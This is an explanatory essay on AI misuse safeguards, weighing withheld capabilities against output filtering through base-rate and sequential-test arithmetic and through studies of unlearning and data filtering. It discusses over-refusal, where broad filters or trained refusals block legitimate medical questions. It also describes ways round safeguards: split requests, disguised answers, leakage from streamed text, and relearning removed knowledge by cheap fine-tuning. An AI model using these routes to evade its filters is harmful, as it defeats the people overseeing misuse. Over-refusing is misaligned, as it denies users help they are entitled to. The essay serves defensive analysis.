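# Withholding AI Capabilities versus Filtering Output as It Is Generated

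## Withholding a capability and filtering the output

A large language model that can explain how a vaccine works may also contain enough knowledge of microbiology to help someone grow a dangerous pathogen. The developer can prevent this in two broad ways. The first is to withhold the capability regardless of the request, by leaving the knowledge out of the model, removing a tool, blocking a subject, or keeping the whole model from most users. The second is to leave the capability in place and run an in-stream filter, which scores each answer as the model generates it and can stop the answer partway. Many companies do some of both.

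Withholding has a longer public history than output filtering. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that it would not release its new text generator, GPT-2, because of concerns about malicious use, and released a much smaller model instead. It then released larger versions in stages. Later that year it published the full model with its weights, the 1.5 billion adjustable numbers that store what the model learned in training.

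### One token at a time

A model does not compose an answer whole. It takes the request, computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the text, and starts again with the longer text as its input. Microsoft's *Performance and latency*, a guide for customers of its cloud service, compares this to a programming loop that runs once per token. The guide also gives a formula for how long a reply takes:

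total time = time to first token + (time between tokens × number of tokens)

Suppose the first token takes half a second, each later one takes 20 milliseconds, and the answer runs to 600 tokens, or roughly 450 words. These figures are invented but plausible. The full answer takes about 12.5 seconds, and the user sees an empty screen until then if the product holds the text back until it is complete. If the product instead streams the answer, sending each token as it is generated, she can start reading after half a second, though the last word arrives no sooner. OpenAI's *Latency optimization* ranks streaming as the most effective way to shorten a user's wait and says that ChatGPT would feel very different without it.

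Streaming makes filtering harder. A filter that runs on the finished answer can check the whole text, but only after a streaming product has shown it to the user. Filtering during generation means checking partial answers, which OpenAI's *Streaming API responses* warns developers may be more difficult to evaluate.

### Classifiers and their two kinds of error

A filter uses a classifier, a model that scores text as allowed or harmful. After *t* tokens, the classifier gives a score *p*(*t*), which can be interpreted as the estimated probability that the text is harmful. The developer chooses a threshold τ, and the filter stops the answer as soon as *p*(*t*) ≥ τ. Classifiers differ in their inputs. An exchange classifier scores the answer together with the request. A probe is a very small classifier that takes as input the main model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes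 to produce each token, instead of the text.

Any such system will block some harmless requests and answers (false positives) and let some harmful ones through (missed harms). Lowering τ catches more harmful texts but also blocks more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. As long as some harmless texts score higher than some harmful ones, no setting of τ eliminates both kinds of mistake.

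A developer may first decide how much blocking users will tolerate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes filters built at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. One of them, an exchange classifier, scores the answer in batches of tokens as the model produces them. The researchers set its threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and then measured how often attackers got past it. When they ran a later version silently on Anthropic's live traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or one in 2,000. Neither figure is strictly a false-positive rate, because some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful. A low flag rate also doesn't show how much harm the classifier missed.

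A better classifier cannot fix every error, because many requests are dual-use, meaning they serve good and bad ends equally well, and the wording does not show which the user has in mind. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A chemist on that project and a would-be poisoner could type the same question, and a classifier that sees only the text cannot tell who is asking or why.

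### Seven places to act, and one pharmacist

*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, catalogues the available controls. This section divides them slightly more finely, by the seven places where they act: the training data, the weights, access to the model, its tools, the topic, the individual request, and the answer as the model generates it.

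A hospital pharmacist with a suspected case of botulism on the ward might ask an AI model how botulinum toxin acts on nerves, how soon symptoms appear and what the antitoxin does. Her questions are harmless, but the subject is dual-use because botulinum toxin is a licensed medicine in tiny doses and also a potential weapon.

The earliest way to withhold a capability is pretraining data filtering, which leaves material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried this with medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered models did about as well as guessing on medical exam questions, and their free-form answers to common health questions scored ten times worse for correctness. Such a model would probably give the pharmacist a muddled or false answer, with no warning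 that anything was missing, which is worse for her than a refusal. The developer can still train the model to decline medical questions, as Rathi and Radford also showed. Unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge from the weights of a model that already has it, would leave her with much the same gap.

Restricting access leaves the model's knowledge intact and limits who can use it. Anthropic offers the model described in *Claude Mythos 5.2* only to vetted organisations, while the publicly available Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with more safeguards. Giving vetted users a model with some safeguards lifted is called trusted access. The pharmacist may get a full answer if her hospital has been vetted, but otherwise she has to use another model. She may not be able to get access on her own, since OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, for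 example, is for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company.

Tools are the search engines, databases and code runners that a developer connects to a model. Without web search, the model can still explain the toxin to the pharmacist from what it learned in training, but it can't give her this month's guidance on obtaining antitoxin. That loss is small, but losing a tool would matter much more if she had asked the model to check the hospital's stock and place an order.

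A topic restriction bars a model from discussing a subject, such as toxins, with anyone. The developer might train the model to refuse the subject or write the ban into its standing instructions. In both cases the knowledge stays in the weights, and the model refuses even a pharmacist who explains why she is asking. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers who keep fixing gaps in trained refusals can end up with a model that refuses legitimate medical questions.

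A request-level classifier scores what the pharmacist has typed before the model writes anything. She then gets a full answer, no answer, or a fallback, in which a less capable model takes her question. Anthropic's Fable models usually use the fallback. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a large fraction of dual-use biology questions, including toxicology, currently go to the weaker Claude Opus 5, and users see a notice when this happens. Yet in an August announcement, Anthropic promised healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks. A question about a poisoned patient is both a toxicology question and a clinical one, so her result depends on how the classifier categorizes it. The checks also cover files and search results, so a toxicology handbook she attached could trigger a block even if her question alone would not.

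The last place is the answer itself. With an in-stream filter, the model starts writing, and the pharmacist reads how the toxin blocks nerve signals and when symptoms begin. The answer finishes if it stays clinical, but if it turns to how the bacterium makes the toxin in culture, the score may pass the threshold and the text stops, perhaps mid-sentence. By then she has most of what she needed. A poisoner reading the same answer would also keep whatever appeared before it stopped.

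### Place and width are separate choices

Where a restriction acts and how much it covers are separate decisions, so those seven places do not form a scale from blunt to precise, with the training data at one end and token-by-token filtering at the other.

A method that works on small pieces of text can still withhold a broad subject. Rathi and Radford removed single tokens from the training data, which is about as fine-grained as filtering gets, and used this to remove the whole of medicine. The classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues tested also work at a fine grain, checking the answer as it is generated, but they target only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer sets a classifier's scope through the written rules and the examples used to train it. If the developer changed the rule from "instructions for weaponising a pathogen" to "anything about biology"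 and retrained the classifier, it would block the entire subject while still checking the same tokens at the same moment. Anthropic did something close to this in 2026, when it launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked almost all biology queries, and narrowed them later.

The pharmacist would find it hard to tell a filter that broad from a withheld topic, because the filter stops the answer at the first sentence about nerve signals, which counts as biology. Withholding can also be narrow, as when a developer disconnects one database and leaves everything else alone. The word "topic" describes how much is blocked more than where, because a ban on a subject still has to be enforced in the model's trained behaviour, at the request or in the answer.

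If users complain that a filter blocks too much, the rule may be too broad, and enforcing the same rule by withholding the capability would not help them. Likewise, a narrow filter that almost nobody notices does not prove that filtering is less restrictive than withholding. A fair comparison would test both methods with equally broad rules, and few published studies do that.

### Four tests

Four things can be measured, at least roughly, for any restriction: delay, partial-output leakage, its resistance to split requests, and over-refusal.

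Delay is the extra time a user waits because of the safeguard. Leaving knowledge out of the model's weights adds no delay, but filtering does. Microsoft tells customers that its content filters add delay and suggests that those with low-risk applications might consider turning them off. One compromise is to check the text in chunks and release each chunk once it passes. At the speeds assumed earlier, holding back 50 tokens delays the first words by about a second, plus the time the check takes.

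Partial-output leakage is harmful text that reaches the user before the filter stops the answer. It does not occur if the model lacks the knowledge or if the filter holds the entire answer until the checks are done. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, part of the documentation for its Guardrails toolkit, describes two modes that developers can choose between. The default mode shows nothing until every check has finished. Streaming mode shows text immediately while the checks run, and the documentation warns that violating content "may briefly appear". A user who records the stream with a program can keep that content. Checking and releasing the text in chunks reduces leakage but does not eliminate it, since a passage that seemed harmless when released can become part of a harmful answer later.

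The Frontier Model Forum warns that users can get past classifiers by splitting a harmful task into steps that each look harmless, or by spreading it over several accounts. Removing the capability is less vulnerable to this, because the model lacks the knowledge however the task is divided. But the Forum also cautions that a model can piece together a dangerous ability from training material that seemed harmless separately, such as general chemistry and unrelated optimisation techniques.

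When a filter blocks a legitimate request, a false positive for the developer is an over-refusal for the user. Withholding a capability also denies legitimate users help, but these failures are harder to count. The developer can log each request a filter blocks, review it and adjust the threshold. If a model that never learned toxicology gives a pharmacist a bad answer, the developer has no refusal to log.

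### When the developer publishes the weights

All of this applies only when the developer runs the model on its own computers and users reach it over a network. Many developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download. Knowledge that the developer removed is missing from every copy, but a filter is separate software that somebody who downloads the weights can choose not to run. Companies that build products on a published model can add their own filters, but a person who wants the harmful answer has no reason to.

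*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, explains that a developer who releases a model's weights also loses the ability to decide who gets access, watch for misuse or roll back the release. A company that keeps a model closed can still open it at any time.

That gives developers of open models a strong reason to remove knowledge before release, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists data filtering among the techniques that developers have begun to use in released models. It also warns that malicious users can disable safeguards by retraining a model on harmful examples, and that nobody yet knows how well the protections withstand real attacks. Someone who has the weights can also try to teach the model what its developer left out. Researchers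 use the term "relearning" for cases where removed knowledge returns after a little further training.

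## What theory says about filters and their limits

Suppose a model handles a million exchanges and ten of them are harmful. A filter catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. It will raise nine true alarms and about 500 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. These figures are invented, though 0.05% matches the share of live traffic that one of Anthropic's filters flagged. The calculation is an application of Bayes' theorem:

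share of alarms that are real = (harmful share × detection rate) ÷ (harmful share × detection rate + harmless share × false-positive rate)

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before language models existed. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer network that logs a million events a day, 20 of them traces of a break-in. If a detector catches 70% of those traces and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000, about 58% of its alarms are real. Catching every trace would raise that only to about 66%, because harmless events far outnumber the traces. Axelsson expected that security staff would soon learn to ignore a system if half its alarms were false.

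When a filter blocks automatically, its false alarms inconvenience users instead of wearing out staff, and a developer might well accept 500 wrong blocks in a million exchanges. But the filter's alarms would be poor grounds for closing accounts, since about 98 in every 100 would involve a harmless user. For at least half of its alarms to be correct, the filter in the example could wrongly flag at most about one in 110,000 harmless exchanges.

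Base rates matter for withholding too. If 5,000 of the million exchanges concern biology, including all ten harmful ones, a developer who withholds the whole subject stops all ten but also blocks 4,990 harmless ones, roughly ten times as many as the filter does. A filter with an equally broad rule would block as many harmless exchanges as withholding does.

### Checking the same answer many times

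That example counts one decision per exchange. A filter that scores every token makes a new decision each time, and every decision is another chance to misfire. If the filter has a false-alarm rate of *a* per token, and its errors at different tokens are independent, the chance that it wrongly stops a harmless answer of *n* tokens is:

1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ

A filter that wrongly flags one token in 100,000 would cut off about 2% of harmless 2,000-token answers. To lower that to 0.05%, it could wrongly flag only about one token in four million.

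A filter that checks whole sentences instead of single tokens has fewer chances to err, but its errors can still add up. If a sentence averages 20 tokens, a 2,000-token answer gets 100 checks instead of 2,000, though the filter has to wait for each sentence to end. *SentGuard* (2026) proposes judging whole sentences on the grounds that single tokens carry too little meaning and produce unstable verdicts. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard model that screened answers one sentence at a time and, at its lower threshold, interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers. The researchers chose that threshold to catch harmful answers early, and they note that a real product would accept more misses in return for fewer false alarms.

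A developer can also avoid the multiplication by setting the threshold according to errors per answer. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, count a false alarm whenever the monitor goes off anywhere in a safe answer. They then take a sample of *n* answers already labelled safe and pick the most sensitive threshold that satisfies:

*n*/(*n*+1) × (share of safe answers flagged) + 1/(*n*+1) ≤ ε

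Here ε is the highest false-alarm rate the developer will tolerate. The guarantee holds on average over possible samples, and it doesn't require tokens to be independent. To guarantee a rate of at most 0.05%, the developer needs at least 1,999 safe answers, even if the filter flags none of them.

The guarantee also depends on future answers resembling the sample. That is a fair assumption for ordinary harmless traffic but a poor one for a matching guarantee about missed harms, because attackers look for answers unlike anything the developer has collected. In Schirmer and colleagues' experiments, this simple threshold performed about as well as more elaborate statistical tests and raised its alarms earlier. The choice of classifier seemed to matter more. One trained to spot harm token by token caught nearly every harmful answer in its dataset, while a general-purpose safety classifier caught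 under 80% in a different dataset, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

### How much text a filter needs

A filter can also add up evidence as the answer grows, instead of judging each token separately. Wald (1945) set out the mathematics in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. Factories used it for quality control, with an inspector testing items one at a time and stopping as soon as the results were clear enough.

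Applied to text, the test compares how likely each token would be in a harmful answer with how likely it would be in a harmless one. The logarithm of that ratio is the token's evidence, measured in nats (one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7). The filter keeps a running total and stops the answer when the total reaches:

ln((1 − β)/α)

In this formula, α is the false-alarm rate and β is the share of harmful answers the filter misses. With 0.1% false alarms and 5% misses, the filter needs ln(950), or about 6.9, nats of evidence. If each token of a harmful answer supplies 0.1 nat on average, the filter needs about 69 tokens, or roughly 50 words.

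A filter that shows text immediately will leak some of what it should block, even if it works as designed. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with error rates as low as those of Wald's sequential probability ratio test needs fewer observations on average. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) explains that the test's formula is slightly off in practice because it assumes that the running total of evidence lands exactly on the threshold, when it usually jumps past it.

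The expected wait is inversely proportional to the evidence per observation, a relation that *On Distributed and Asynchronous Sampling of Gaussian Processes* (2023) derives for independent data. A classifier that extracts twice as much evidence from each token therefore halves the wait. Cutting false alarms tenfold adds only 2.3 nats to the evidence required, or 23 tokens to the wait. If the request already supplies 3 nats, an exchange classifier needs only about 39 more tokens.

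Wald's test treats the whole answer as either harmful or harmless, but an answer can start innocently and turn. Statisticians call the task of spotting such a turn change-point detection. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applied it to hallucinations, the false statements that models make up, rather than to dangerous content. A classical bound puts the shortest possible average delay at about:

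ln(γ) ÷ evidence per token

Itkin estimated that each token carried about 3.5 nats of information, which gives a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens when γ, the average number of tokens between false alarms, is 100. The best detectors caught fewer than a third of cases and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch them. Much of the shortfall arose because the detector's score captured only about 0.8 of the 3.5 nats.

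Even that performance came with a false alarm every 100 tokens, or about 20 in a 2,000-token answer, which is far too many for a content filter. To wrongly stop only 0.1% of such answers, the average gap between false alarms (γ) would have to be about two million tokens, which requires 14.5 nats of evidence. At 0.1 nat per token, the minimum delay becomes 145 tokens, roughly double what it would be if the start of the harm were known.

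All these delay calculations, and the 2% figure for long answers, assume that tokens are independent, but a model chooses each token based on the earlier ones, and a classifier's scores for neighbouring tokens tend to move together. Itkin measured a correlation of 0.94 between one score and the next. The 2% figure is therefore too high, because false alarms cluster in the same answers, and since neighbouring scores partly repeat the same evidence, the figure of 69 tokens is too optimistic. This dependence is hard to correct for. In Itkin's data, the standard adjustment predicted a delay of about 126 tokens, but the actual delay was 11.5. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests modelling each score as dependent on earlier scores, and some probe designers smooth the scores over neighbouring tokens.

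An attacker can also try to reduce the evidence each token gives the classifier by making a harmful answer look ordinary. As that evidence approaches zero, the number of tokens the classifier needs to detect the harm grows without limit.

### Theorems about what filters cannot do

Several theorems concern the extreme case, in which the filter has nothing to go on at all.

Rice's theorem (1953) establishes that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies this to the code that models write. No filter can correctly sort every program a model might write into malware and harmless software. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) extends the point to outputs in general. An exact filter exists only if the set of forbidden outputs is decidable, meaning that some procedure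 can always determine in finite time whether an output is forbidden. This limit also applies when the filter is a language model.

These results hold only if length is unlimited. Glukhov and colleagues concede that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. Any finite set of answers is decidable in principle, because someone could label each one, but there are far too many possible 2,000-token answers to label.

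Another theorem in the same 2023 paper does cover answers of limited length. It assumes that a model can disguise its answer on request and the user can undo the disguise, but the filter sees only the disguised text and cannot decode it. A filter that judges by meaning should treat a disguised harmful answer like the plain version. But any text might be a disguised harmful answer, so the filter has to allow everything or block everything. An exchange classifier has an advantage because it also sees the request. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result does not apply to filters that see both the request and the answer, and they did not consider filters that use the model's internal activations.

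In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) ask whether a good filter could run with a practical amount of computation. Their proofs rely on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long, fixed series of steps to solve. Cryptographers believe these puzzles exist, but nobody has proved it.

Ball and colleagues' main theorem shows that if a filter on requests runs much faster than the model, there are models for which it cannot tell certain harmful requests from innocent ones. Another theorem covers filters on answers. For any model, there is an altered model and a definition of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the altered model's harmful answers from the original's safe ones. The filter sees the request and the answer together, and the result holds even if it uses more computing time than the model. This theorem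 therefore applies to exchange classifiers, which the strict 2023 result does not cover. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters without access to a model's internals cannot guarantee safety.

### What worst-case theorems leave open

A proof that some undetectable attack exists does not show how hard the attack is to find or use. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways. Their theorem about answers also fits some harms better than others. Their example is a business plan that quietly steers a company away from certain clients, where the damage may show only when somebody carries out the plan. A would-be poisoner, by contrast, needs instructions he can read. A filter at least as capable as he is could read them too, unless he has a decryption key that the filter lacks.

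Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. In 2016, attackers stole more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had once seemed contrived. This history is a good reason not to promise that a filter will stop everything. It doesn't make filters useless, and *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* explicitly rejects that conclusion. If the easiest way past a filter takes weeks of expert work, the filter will stop most people who want a harmful answer. Only tests with real attackers can establish whether it takes that long.

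The theorems also do not show that probes must fail, though probes still might. The theorems do not apply to a model that really lacks the dangerous knowledge either, because the proofs assume a model that can produce harmful output.

### Harmless answers that add up

Split requests are a more practical threat because they need no disguise. Glukhov and colleagues argued in 2023 that a user can ask for the parts of something forbidden in separate conversations and then combine them. For instance, each function in a piece of malware may be ordinary code. Even an exchange classifier may flag nothing if it judges each conversation separately.

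A user who requests a forbidden document in parts must still know which parts to request and how they fit together. At one extreme, a model that supplied only single letters would not help anyone write the document, because the user would already have to know the text to put the letters in order. The danger therefore depends on how much of the difficulty lies in obtaining the parts rather than assembling them.

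Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, try to measure what such a user gains. They consider a question whose correct answer would be dangerous, and compare the attacker's confidence in that answer before the conversation (*p*₀) and after it (*p*₁):

leakage = *p*₁ × ln(*p*₁/*p*₀)

An attacker whose confidence in an answer rises from 10% to 90% gains about 2 nats of information. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but it yields only 0.02 nats because the attacker still almost certainly doesn't know the answer. By this measure, a conversation can leak dangerous information even if every sentence in it is harmless. In experiments by Glukhov and colleagues, splitting a question into smaller ones extracted more information from a filtered model than a standard jailbreak did.

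The 2024 paper also proves that if a filter holds the expected leakage to ε per question, *k* questions can leak at most *k*ε, plus a term for any dependence between the answers. Ignoring that term, 20 questions at 0.1 nat each could leak up to 2 nats, as much as the attacker gained in going from 10% to 90%. To keep the total for 20 questions to 0.1 nat, the developer would have to allow no more than 0.005 nat per question.

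A leakage limit also makes a filter less useful to legitimate users. One scheme in the paper gives the real answer some of the time and a blank the rest of the time. If a real answer could leak 0.1 nat and the limit is 0.005, the scheme can answer only one time in 20, even when the user has a good reason for asking. That is too unreliable to sell. A cleverer filter could do better, but the paper also proves a bound on the usefulness of any filter with a leakage limit. Roughly, the filter cannot help a legitimate user much if she wants to know nearly the same thing as the attacker. The limit would therefore affect a pharmacist asking about antitoxin less than a microbiologist asking how the bacterium produces its toxin.

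These limits apply to the worst case, in which the attacker chooses the best possible questions, and they assume that the filter treats each conversation separately. A developer can instead look for patterns across a user's conversations, or restrict who may use the model. Glukhov and colleagues recommended both measures in 2023, arguing that developers should treat misuse as a security problem instead of relying on ever better classifiers.

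### Theory against withholding

Removing knowledge from a model avoids the problem of disguised answers, but the argument about combining harmless pieces still applies. Glukhov and colleagues (2024) describe knowledge as "compositional, interdependent, and dual-use". The developer has to divide the model's knowledge into a forget set to remove and a retain set to keep. If a fact in the forget set follows from facts in the retain set, a model that reasons well may work it out again. Removing those related facts too makes the model less useful to everyone who needed them.

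That loss can also make people less safe. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* points out that withholding permissible information may keep people from recognising a danger. For example, a doctor who has never seen botulism might miss it if the model can no longer describe the symptoms.

Users can also supply knowledge the model lacks by pasting in a scientific paper or connecting a search tool. The model then needs only general skill at reading and explaining, which developers have good reason to keep. Removing knowledge still hinders attackers somewhat, because they must know what is missing, find it and judge whether the source is right. This takes considerable effort for a rare laboratory technique but little for anything in an undergraduate textbook.

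These arguments suggest a reason to keep a filter even on a model with knowledge removed. If an attacker pastes in the missing paper, a classifier that checks attachments can flag it, whereas removing knowledge from the model has no effect on what the user adds. The arguments are not a theorem, and they don't estimate how many steps a model can bridge or how much material a user must supply.

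## Experiments on removing knowledge from the model

After removing knowledge of a subject from a model, researchers usually test how badly the model does on that subject and fine-tune it (train it a little further) to see how quickly it relearns the subject. Many measure both with loss, a number that is higher the worse the model predicts the next token of a text. Training lowers the loss, so a model with a high loss on medical papers has probably learned little medicine.

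Relearning is mainly a threat to models whose weights are published, but it is also a useful test for models that a company keeps on its own computers. If very brief training restores a model's knowledge of a subject, that knowledge was probably still in the weights, and a clever prompt might elicit it too.

### Scrambling the activations

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gave researchers a common test for unlearning. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cover material that is closely related to dangerous knowledge but not dangerous itself. The paper also introduced an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which researchers still use as a standard comparison.

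RMU works on the activations that one layer of the model passes to the next. The developer chooses a layer, draws a random direction *u* and fixes a length *c*. She runs text from the forget set through the model and measures how far the activations at that layer lie from the random point *c·u*. She then runs text from the retain set through both the model and an untouched copy, and measures how far apart their activations are. Finally, she adjusts the weights to shrink the sum of the two distances, and repeats the process with new text:

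loss = ‖*h*(forget) − *c·u*‖² + ‖*h*(retain) − *h*₀(retain)‖²

Here *h* denotes the activations of the model in training and *h*₀ those of the untouched copy. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) explains, the first term drives the activations for forget-set text towards a random target. Later layers then receive noise whenever the text is about a topic in that set, such as virology. The second term keeps the activations for all other text as they were.

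Li and colleagues reported that RMU lowered scores on WMDP while preserving general ability in areas such as biology and computer science. But RMU's loss function measures only activations, so a model can reach a low loss and still hold the facts in its weights.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes attacks which suggest that knowledge remains in the model after unlearning. Fine-tuning an RMU model on as few as ten examples unrelated to the removed subject restored most of its hazardous capabilities. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model virology, so the model must have retained that knowledge. Another attack, which changed no weights, raised the model's score on WMDP's biology questions to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning and 25% for guessing.

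*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses a test that helps to distinguish recovering old knowledge from learning it again. The researchers train a model to unlearn a set of facts, fine-tune it on some of them, and test it on the rest. If facts that the fine-tuning didn't cover return, they were probably still in the weights. The paper cites earlier evaluations in which recovery rates exceeded 88%. It also warns that fine-tuning on harmless tasks can undo unlearning, so a company that adapts a published model for its customers might restore dangerous knowledge by accident.

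Newer methods resist attacks better. The same paper proposes one called MCU. After an attack, a model treated with MCU had markedly lower scores on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, and it remained useful for other work. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a copy of the model to keep relearning the forbidden subject, and uses that copy to find what still needs erasing. The method changes a weight only when the change doesn't harm performance on the retain set. It beat an earlier method, TAR, by 40% on models with up to a billion weights.

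Sondej and colleagues also ran hundreds of smaller trials, in which almost every technique raised the loss on the forget set, but relearning typically brought it straight back down. They tried only fine-tuning as an attack, and they leave open whether their method removes a capability or just makes it harder to recover.

### Copying the model and leaving the knowledge behind

An experiment with Korean helps explain why unlearning is so easy to reverse. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two gave almost identical outputs in both languages. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

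The researchers also trained a model with random starting weights to imitate the same English-only model. It learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. All three models behaved alike before the fine-tuning, so an inspector could not have told from their answers alone which one still had Korean in its weights.

Distillation means training one model to imitate another's outputs, and companies already use it to make cheaper versions of large models. Lee and colleagues propose unlearning a subject first and distilling afterwards. The new model learns only from the old one's outputs, so it doesn't pick up knowledge that the old model still holds but no longer shows. They tested this with three unlearning methods, including RMU, on Korean and on arithmetic, where the aim was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The distilled models relearned what had been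 removed much more slowly than models that had only gone through unlearning. In some cases they relearned it almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

Distillation cannot fix poor unlearning. In the arithmetic test, the model produced by RMU got only 62% of the additions and subtractions right and still solved 6.8% of the multiplications and divisions. A method that makes the model's answers to forbidden questions as uncertain as possible did better, with 80% and 1.3%, and distilling its model gave a better result.

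Training a new model from random weights is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. They call this UNDO, and the damage follows a simple formula:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + αβ × random noise

A larger α erases more of the old model, and β sets the size of the noise. Distillation then restores the general skills. Damaging the model more made it more resistant to relearning but required longer distillation. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the computation and requiring labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

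The results were weaker on an existing model, Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights. UNDO slowed the relearning of WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material, but scores on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, fell by 4.88% on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model too little, since they distilled it on text equal to 0.015% of its original training data, much less than a large company could afford.

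### Leaving out whole documents

A developer who filters the training data doesn't have to erase knowledge from the model later. The largest language models in these filtering experiments come from *Deep Ignorance* (2025). O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each on 550 billion tokens, aiming to teach them general biology but not the kind of knowledge that WMDP tests.

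The filter has two stages. A language model first drew up a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 biology papers, and a simple program flagged every document that contained at least two of them. It flagged about 8% of the documents in the main training data. A small classifier can then read the flagged documents and return the harmless ones to the training data. The whole process used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

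In the main training data, the researchers removed every document flagged by the keyword list, without using the classifier. In a shorter final phase with more scientific text, one version again removed every flagged document, or 9.36% of all documents. Another used the classifier to decide which flagged documents to remove, which reduced the share removed to 4.96%.

A model can score 46% on WMDP's biology questions by always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the remaining multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles activations much as RMU does, suppressed the knowledge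 slightly more on those questions. The filtered models showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

Filtering did much better than circuit breaking under attack. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times what methods applied after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't restore the filtered knowledge.

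Reversing the filtering by fine-tuning is still cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the price of one such fine-tuning run at about $50 in rented computing, and estimate that someone could reverse the filtering for less than $100. They assume that the attacker already has suitable texts. O'Brien and colleagues agree that the computing is cheap, but argue that obtaining the texts may be the main obstacle. The WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material might be even harder to assemble. Nobody has measured how much of such material an attacker would need.

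Maiwald and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which they left viral proteins out of the training data for protein models. These models learn from amino acid sequences instead of text, and developers usually publish them. The filtered models got worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly changed on others, but the decline was uneven across viral families. Retroviruses accounted for about three-quarters of it in the largest model, which has 3 billion weights. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance and cost at most about $80.

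An attacker who can include the missing facts in the prompt may not need to fine-tune the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the summary.

Circuit breaking stopped the models from using the passage, so the two methods complement each other. None of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues also trained the model on deliberately false biology, hoping to make the truth harder to learn. This added little and often raised the model's scores.

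### Leaving out single tokens

A filter that removes whole documents discards a lot of harmless text. An article about hydroponic farming might mention salmonella once, and the filter has to keep or discard the entire article. In their work on medicine, Rathi and Radford compared document filtering with two ways of filtering single tokens. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. Token removal replaces them with a placeholder, so the model doesn't see them. Loss masking keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model may learn some medicine from the context.

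They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights and expressed the damage as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model ÷ computation an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

For the largest models, token removal produced a more than 7,000-fold slowdown, meaning the filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Document filtering produced a slowdown of about 30-fold. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

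These ratios describe how well a model predicts text, so a 7,000-fold slowdown does not mean that a model is 7,000 times worse at medicine. The near-chance exam scores, which are more tangible, came from MedMCQA, drawn from Indian medical entrance exams, and from questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. In a free-form answer, one model wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria".

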